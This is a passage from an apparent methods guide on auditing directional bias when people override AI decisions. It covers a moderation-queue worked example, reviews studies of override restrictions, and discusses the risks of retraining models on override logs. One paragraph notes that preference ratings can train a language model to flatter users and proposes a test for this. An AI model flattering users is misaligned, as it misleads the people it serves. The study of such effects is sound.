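Suppose the re-reviewers find four harmful posts among the 600. The Clopper–Pearson method, which suits small counts, gives a 95% confidence interval of about 0.2% to 1.7% for the error rate. Among all 8,730 posts, that means between 16 and 148 harmful ones, with a best estimate of 58.

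The auditor has counted all the other errors, which are 270 wrongly blocked posts and 20 that reviewers wrongly restored. The estimated bias is therefore 270 − 20 − 58, or 192 posts towards blocking. Replacing the 58 with 148 and then with 16 gives an interval from 102 to 234. The bias is clearly towards blocking, but its size is uncertain, and all of that uncertainty comes from posts that nobody changed.

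Re-reviewing those posts is necessary to establish the direction of the bias, though auditors may be tempted to skip them because the overrides look more interesting. If the auditor had re-reviewed only the 420 overrides, there could have been anywhere from 0 to 850 errors among the kept blocks and from 0 to 8,730 among the kept allows. The bias could then have been anywhere from 980 posts towards blocking to 8,600 towards allowing.

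When groups have different chances of selection, each re-reviewed post needs a weight:

*Weight = posts in the group ÷ posts re-reviewed from that group*

Each sampled post in the kept allows has a weight of 8,730 ÷ 600, or 14.55, so the four errors found there represent about 58. Posts in the other groups have a weight of 1. Weighting lowers the estimated error rate from 16% (294 of 1,870 posts) to 3.5% (348 of 10,000).

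A simple formula gives the approximate number of posts to sample from a large group:

*Sample size ≈ 4 × N² × p × (1 − p) ÷ m²*

Here *N* is the size of the group, *p* is the expected share of errors and *m* is the acceptable margin of error, in posts. With 8,730 posts, an expected error rate of 0.7% and a margin of 50 posts either way, the auditor needs a sample of about 850. Halving the margin to 25 posts raises that to about 3,400. The formula slightly overestimates the sample needed when the sample is a large part of the group. It also assumes the interval is symmetrical, which is only an approximation when errors are rare.

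The posts may contain errors even if the auditor finds none in the sample. A common rule of thumb puts the upper limit on the error rate at 3 divided by the sample size. If the auditor checked 600 posts and found no errors, the error rate could still be as high as 0.5%, or about 44 of the 8,730 posts.

For a fixed number of re-reviews, sampling each group in proportion to *N* × √(*p* × (1 − *p*)) gives the most precise estimate, where *N* is the group's size and *p* is its error rate, estimated from a small pilot. A sample of 1,000 would include about 600 kept allows, 250 kept blocks, 110 changes to block and 40 changes to allow. The interval for the bias would run from roughly 90 to 250 posts, not much wider than with 1,870 re-reviews.

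All these intervals describe the 10,000 posts in the log. They don't account for mistakes in the re-review, and they don't predict next month's bias, which will also depend on who is working. For a rough forecast, the auditor can recalculate the bias a thousand times, each time using a new set of reviewers drawn at random from the log, with repeats allowed. The spread of the results shows how much the measured bias depends on a few reviewers.

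### Step 6: test rival explanations

A bias of 190 posts towards blocking sounds as if the reviewers prefer to block. To check, the auditor can ask how they treated the AI's right and wrong outputs in each direction:

| | AI had allowed the post | AI had blocked the post |
|---|---|---|
| AI was wrong, reviewer corrected it | 120 of 180 (67%) | 130 of 250 (52%) |
| AI was right, reviewer changed it anyway | 150 of 8,820 (1.7%) | 20 of 750 (2.7%) |

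The reviewers were no more likely to overturn a correct decision to allow a post than a correct decision to block one. They wrongly blocked far more posts than they wrongly restored because the AI had correctly allowed far more posts than it had correctly blocked.

Overall, the reviewers corrected 58% of the AI's errors and spoiled 1.8% of its correct outputs. If they had been even-handed, doing both at the same rates in each direction, the final decisions would have included about 261 wrong blocks and 89 wrong allows, a bias of about 173 posts. Most of the actual bias of 190 posts could therefore arise without any preference for blocking. Telling these reviewers to be less cautious might do little good, but helping them avoid slips on harmless posts could remove many of the wrong blocks.

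One sign of a tilt in the table is that reviewers corrected 67% of the wrong allows but 52% of the wrong blocks. The gap is 15 percentage points, with a margin of error of about 9 points. Reviewers may be more alert to harmful posts, or the AI's wrong allows may be easier to spot. Auditors could distinguish between these explanations by seeding errors that are equally hard to spot in both directions.

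The auditor can test other explanations with fields already in the log:

- If reviewers had information that the re-reviewers lacked, some of the 150 "wrong" blocks may have been right. The auditor can have new people judge those posts with everything that was on the original reviewer's screen and see how many remain wrong.
- If reviewers were using a stricter threshold than the platform intended, their wrong blocks should cluster just below the AI's cut-off, whereas slips would occur at all scores.
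- If restoring a post takes more work than blocking one, reviewers should correct fewer wrong blocks during busy hours.
- If reviewers approved the AI's outputs without reading them, the errors they missed should be concentrated among the fastest decisions.

These tests can narrow down the causes but rarely identify a single one, because a reviewer who is tired, short of time and worried about harmful posts would produce several of the patterns at once.

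### Errors that invalidate an audit

Some mistakes can reverse the result or leave it without meaning, however large the log:

- **Mixing model versions.** Suppose the AI blocks 1,000 posts in March and, after an update, 3,000 in April. Reviewers who restore 15% in both months make 150 permissive overrides and then 450, and appear to have become more lenient.
- **Counting unexamined outputs as agreement.** If reviewers had opened only 2,000 of the 9,000 allowed posts, their 270 changes would have been 13.5% of what they examined, not 3%.
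- **Adjusting for something the override changed.** The federal probation study that compared people at the same final risk level made this mistake, because the officers had set that level themselves.
- **Judging with hindsight.** Re-reviewers, like the experts who grade clinical alerts, should not know what happened after the decision.
- **Testing many reviewers and reporting the outliers.** With 20 reviewers who are all alike and a 5% significance test for each, the chance of flagging at least one is 64%.
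- **Dropping cases that the re-reviewers could not decide.** If most of those are posts that reviewers blocked, leaving them out can hide the bias. The auditor should calculate the result twice, first counting all the undecided cases as right and then as wrong.
- **Applying the result to cases that arrived another way.** A bias among posts that users complained about says little about how the same reviewers handle a random queue.

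### Which test suits which log

| Kind of log | Usable test | What remains uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Forecast adjustments with known outcomes | Regression of the correct movement on raises and cuts, fitted separately | Whether planners meant to forecast or to set a stock level |
| Risk ratings that change supervision | Apply a random half of the requested changes and compare rearrests | Little, if officers comply. Without the experiment, misjudgment and successful supervision can look the same |
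| Bail or lending decisions that hide some outcomes | With near-random assignment, marginal outcome test for the threshold and comparison at equal release or approval rates for skill | How the people detained or declined would have behaved |
| Dismissed alerts | Expert grading of both dismissed and accepted alerts | Dangers that raised no alert, unless experts also grade a sample of those cases |
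| Two-way classifications, such as a moderation queue | Blind re-review of all four groups, with weights | Whether the re-reviewers share the reviewers' lean |
| Appeals | Random samples of unappealed removals and of posts left up | Rare violations, unless the sample is large |
| Approvals of an AI agent's actions | Seeded harmful actions and seeded needless pauses, on a copy of the system | Whether reviewers behave the same way in daily work |
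| Decisions with no agreed answer, such as admissions | Directional rates and comparison of reviewers on similar cases | Whether a lean is a bias |

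## Correcting a lean, and the risk of training AI on override data

Most of the bias in the worked audit could have come from slips rather than caution, so an organisation should choose a remedy that fits the cause. Retailers have run large field experiments on whether to allow overrides at all, but the evidence on restricting overrides in only one direction is mostly indirect.

### Showing reviewers their results

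The fashion retailer Zara gave its managers software that recommended clearance prices. When managers departed from the recommendations, they usually cut prices more deeply, apparently because they worried more about unsold stock than about lost revenue. In *Believing in Analytics*, Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca (2023) studied two changes to what the software displayed. In 2011, Zara began showing managers the revenue measure the software was trying to maximise, which had no significant effect on how often they followed the recommendations. In 2012, it added each manager's own figure for the same week a year earlier. The share of recommendations followed by managers of franchise countries then rose by about 9.5 percentage points, from 46.4%.

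Zara made both changes everywhere at once, so the estimate compares franchise managers with managers of Zara's own stores, who had helped develop the software. It also measures agreement with the software rather than bias. Still, the result suggests that a figure may change little until reviewers have something to compare it with.

Feedback can also change the direction of people's errors. Epping, Caplin and colleagues (2026), in *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI*, ran a field experiment on a platform where people label medical images. Only 20% of the unlabelled images showed cancerous cells, and people tend to miss things that are rare. When half of the practice images with known answers were cancerous, instead of 20%, labellers missed fewer cancerous cells. The labellers worked from scratch, not by overriding an AI, and nobody showed them their error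 rates by direction. A moderation team could test that kind of feedback by telling each reviewer how many of their blocks and restorations a blind re-review had rejected, alongside the team's average.

### Requiring a reason or a second signature

An organisation could require a written reason only for overrides in the direction of the bias. The closest evidence is a study of manufacturing forecasts summarised in *The Folly of Forecasting*. When forecasters had to break sales forecasts down into specific sources of demand, the forecasts became more accurate and less optimistic. Optimism is harder to hide when each part of the forecast needs a source. But the forecasters had to do this for the whole forecast, not just for increases.

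Extra work can also suppress good overrides, as it did in the experiment by Beck and colleagues. When an override needs a second signature, the second person may share the first one's lean. US federal probation officers needed a supervisor's approval for every override, and 99% of their overrides still raised the risk rating.

### Limiting how often people override

In *Discretion in Hiring*, Hoffman, Kahn and Li (2015) studied 15 firms that introduced a job test for low-skilled service work. The test rated applicants green, yellow or red, and managers could hire whomever they liked. Introducing the test increased new workers' tenure by about 25%, so the ratings were informative.

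The researchers then examined about 91,000 hires by 445 managers. They counted an exception whenever a manager hired a lower-rated applicant over a higher-rated one. On average, managers made 22% of the exceptions they could have made. Managers whose exception rate was one standard deviation higher hired people who stayed 6% to 7% less time. At the firms that measured output, the exceptions did not seem to bring in more productive workers either.

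Nobody assigned exception rates at random. The data also don't show job offers, so some managers may have hired a yellow applicant only after the green ones had declined offers. Hoffman and colleagues found the same pattern when they kept only groups of applicants with enough greens to fill every job. They also found that greens whom managers passed over and hired later stayed about 14% longer than the reds hired ahead of them. These greens stayed only 4% longer than yellows hired ahead of them, a difference that could be due to chance.

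These results are better evidence about skill than about direction, because when the number of jobs is fixed, each exception is lenient towards one applicant and harsh towards another. The results support limiting the total number of exceptions, but not restricting only those in one direction.

Kesavan and Kushwaha (2020) tested a one-way override in *Field Experiment on the Profit Implications of Merchants’ Discretionary Power*. A car-parts retailer's software recommended removing certain products from its shops, and merchants could override it by keeping them. In a randomly chosen 15% of shops, the company followed the software regardless. The merchants' overrides reduced profitability by 5.77% overall. However, overrides raised profitability for products whose sales were still growing and lowered it for mature and declining ones, so a complete ban would have prevented the useful overrides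 too.

The later trial at a spare-parts chain covered 17,476 products and 24 merchants, whose changes to the demand forecasts raised profitability by 4.92%. According to *Profit Implications of Judgmental Adjustments to Forecast Inputs*, about two-thirds of the gain came from the 10% of products with the highest gross margins. Overrides lowered profits for some products with below-average margins.

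The merchants in that trial had almost no lean, since their changes moved the average forecast by only 0.32. Their value came from correcting individual errors:

*Change in error variance = variance of the merchants' changes + 2 × covariance of those changes with the software's errors*

The merchants' changes had a variance of 2,361 and a covariance of −2,065 with the software's errors, so they reduced the error variance by about 1,770. Changes unrelated to the errors would only have added noise. An organisation that judged the merchants only by their lean would have missed this reduction.

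### Asking for the missing fact

Reviewers could also record what they know and let the model estimate its effect. Suppose a planner knows that a promotion is coming and would have raised the forecast by 100 units. The planner records the promotion instead, and the model adds 45 units, the increase seen in similar past promotions, so the planner's optimism doesn't affect the forecast. This works only for facts that recur often enough for the model to learn their effect.

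Ibrahim, Kim and Tong (2021) studied this division of labour, in which people's predictions assist an algorithm that makes the decision. *Demand Planning for the Digital Supply Chain* compared several versions in a laboratory experiment and a field study. The methods that learn how much weight to give human judgment performed best. One of them, Human-Guided Learning, was more accurate than ordinary adjustments, statistically corrected adjustments or adding the judgment to the model's inputs. The comparison measured accuracy, so it is unclear how much of the improvement came from removing a lean.

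### Changing the recommendation

A recommendation can shift blame as well as inform, so changing when and how the system makes recommendations may change the overrides. McLaughlin and Spiess asked participants in an online experiment to make 25 hiring decisions each, and randomly varied the algorithm that advised them. Participants did best with an algorithm designed on the assumption that people follow advice mainly when they are unsure. Participants who used it made better decisions than both people without advice and the best algorithm alone.

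The experiment measured the quality of decisions, not their direction. McLaughlin and Spiess also suggest withholding recommendations where people know better. An organisation that does this has to compare final decisions before and after the change. Reviewers can't override recommendations they don't receive, so the override log may look less biased even if the decisions are no less biased.

### The case against restricting one direction

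A rule against overrides in one direction also prevents the correct ones. In the worked audit, banning changes from allow to block would have prevented 150 wrong blocks but left 120 harmful posts up, which is worthwhile only if the two errors are about equally bad. A simulated ban on raising sales forecasts looked much better, but the simulation assumed that planners would otherwise behave as before.

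Some reviewers do better than the model, as about 10% of the bail judges in the mid-Atlantic city appeared to. Hoffman and colleagues warn that limits on overrides could demoralise managers and hurt those with valuable private information.

A trial could test whether a restriction is worthwhile. The organisation would randomly assign some reviewers to need a second signature for overrides in the direction of the bias, and leave the rest unrestricted. It would then blindly re-review a sample of cases from both groups and add up the errors in each direction, weighted by how serious they are. Counting overrides would not be enough, since almost any obstacle reduces them. Assigning whole reviewers, rather than single cases, would also reveal workarounds such as changing the AI's inputs.

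Within the restricted group, the organisation could let through a random half of the overrides that the second person refused, to see what the restriction was blocking. It could also exempt reviewers with good records, provided it checks them on later cases, because some good records are due to luck.

### What a retrained model learns

A model retrained on an override log, with the reviewers' final decisions as the correct answers, learns the reviewers' lean along with their knowledge. The effect depends on why they lean.

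Suppose an AI grades essays that deserve an average of 60, and its grades do average 60. One group of teachers adds four points to whatever the AI suggests. Another group thinks the average should be 64. After the first round, the school retrains the AI on the teachers' final grades, and the AI then reproduces their average.

| | Teachers who always add 4 | Teachers who aim for 64 |
|---|---|---|
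| Round 1, AI's grade → final grade | 60 → 64 | 60 → 64 |
| Round 2, AI's grade → final grade | 64 → 68 | 64 → 64 |
| Lean in the round 2 log | +4 | 0 |
| Directional bias in round 2 | +8 | +4 |

The bias doubles in one group, although the override log shows the same lean as before. In the other group, the overrides disappear because the AI has learned the bias, and the school may wrongly conclude that retraining fixed the problem.

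Using later outcomes as labels avoids this, unless the decisions affect those outcomes. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) simulated an initially unbiased model whose positive decisions made a positive outcome 20% more likely and whose negative decisions made it 20% less likely. Over repeated retraining, its predictions drifted until they were about 0.2 too high for one group and 0.2 too low for the other, then stabilized. Probation data could have a similar problem if supervision changes the chance of rearrest.

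### Experiments on the feedback loop

Glickman and Sharot (2024), in *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, tested part of this loop with people. Fifty participants saw groups of 12 faces for half a second and said whether each group looked more sad or more happy on average. Exactly half of the groups were more sad, but participants chose "more sad" 53% of the time. An image classifier trained on their answers chose it 65% of the time.

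New participants then judged each group of faces, saw the classifier's answer, and could change their own. Their first answers were "more sad" 49.9% of the time before they worked with the classifier and 56.3% while they worked with it, rising to 61.4% in the last block of trials. Asking reviewers to answer before they see the AI's output may therefore not protect them from a lean they have already learned from it. When people replaced the classifier in the chain, the bias did not grow.

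The classifier exaggerated the lean because the labels were noisy. When Glickman and Sharot trained it on accurate labels with a three-point lean added, it reproduced the three points. When they trained it on random labels with the same lean, it labeled every group "more sad", because the most common label was the best prediction for every group. Training a model on decisions from inconsistent reviewers with a small lean could therefore give it a large lean.

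The experiment ran the loop only once and did not train a second classifier on the later participants' answers. Faces shown for half a second are also much harder to judge than most cases at work. Interacting with an accurate AI improved people's judgments, so the loop can also work in the other direction.

### Unchanged cases and preference ratings

Treating unchanged outputs as confirmed labels adds the old model's errors to the reviewers' errors in the training data. In the worked audit, 120 of the 850 blocks that reviewers left in place were wrong, so 14% of those labels would be wrong, all in the same direction. Those reviewers had examined every post, but *From Model Uncertainty to Human Attention* (2026) warns that reviewers may stop inspecting outputs that a system doesn't flag as uncertain. It is safer to treat an output as unlabelled unless the log shows that someone examined it,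 and to check a sample of the examined outputs too.

Developers often train language models on human preferences, for example by asking people which of two answers is better. These ratings can also lean. *Sycophancy and Extended Engagement with Publicly Accessible Generative AI* summarises a 2026 study by Cheng and colleagues, which found that flattering answers increased users' trust in AI and their preference for it, but made them less willing to take responsibility and repair conflicts. If raters react the same way, a model trained on their choices will learn to flatter, even though every rating is sincere. A developer could test for this with pairs of equally accurate answers, only one of which flatters the user.

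### Learning only from decisions that experts agree on

In *Leveraging Expert Consistency to Improve Algorithmic Decision Support*, De-Arteaga, Jeanselme and colleagues (2021) proposed learning from experts' decisions only where the experts agree, and from recorded outcomes elsewhere. Usually only one expert has judged each case, so the researchers estimate agreement indirectly, by training a model to predict the experts' decisions and keeping the cases where its confidence is at least 95%. They then drop cases where that confidence depends on one or a few experts.

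In a test on emergency-department records with 20 simulated experts, a model trained on outcomes alone had an AUC of 0.796, and the combined method reached about 0.86. The combined method still did slightly better than outcomes alone when every expert wrongly turned away 80% of the women who needed priority. When every expert turned away all women, its AUC fell to 0.602, because it treated their shared bias as expertise.

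De-Arteaga and colleagues also applied the method to child-welfare hotline records, where it better identified risky cases that the recorded outcome had missed. They suggest checking whether the new model selects very different shares of each group, as it did in the simulation where the method failed. In override data, experts may also agree because they all followed the same AI, so the method could preserve the old model's errors.

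### Correcting the labels

Majority voting is a common way to clean labels, but it can make a shared lean worse. If each reviewer has a 40% chance of being right about a type of case, a majority of three is right only 35% of the time. Epping and colleagues found this effect in data from students who classified blood cells. When only 10% of the cells were cancerous, individual students missed 51% of the cancerous cells, and groups of seven missed more.

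Their field experiment tested a better correction. Labellers gave probabilities instead of yes-or-no answers, and the researchers adjusted these using images with known answers:

*Log-odds of corrected probability = a + b × log-odds of stated probability*

If labellers say 20% for cells that turn out to be cancerous 35% of the time, setting *a* to 0.77 and *b* to 1 corrects their estimates. The parameter *a* removes a lean, and *b* corrects overconfidence or underconfidence. Adjusting the group's combined probabilities reduced errors, and image classifiers trained on the adjusted labels were also more reliable. This evidence is unusually complete because it covers both the people's labels and the models trained on them.

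*Beyond Hard Labels* (2026) describes methods for estimating a statistic by correcting a large set of machine labels with a smaller set of human ones. The same idea works for override data. In the worked audit, 11.2% of posts were blocked after review. If blind re-review of a random sample shows that this overstates the harmful share by 1.9 percentage points, the corrected share is 9.3%. The correction doesn't fix the individual labels, so a model trained on them would still lean.

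Some developers use other safeguards but have not measured their effect. In *WeVisOne-VL* (2026), the developers of an image-recognition system review a label when the model disagrees with it, and change the label only if the review finds it wrong. They also keep a fixed set of images out of training to monitor the model. A school could also keep out of training a set of essays that independent examiners had graded at an average of 60. The retrained AI would give those essays an average of 64, which would reveal the bias even if teachers had stopped overriding its grades.
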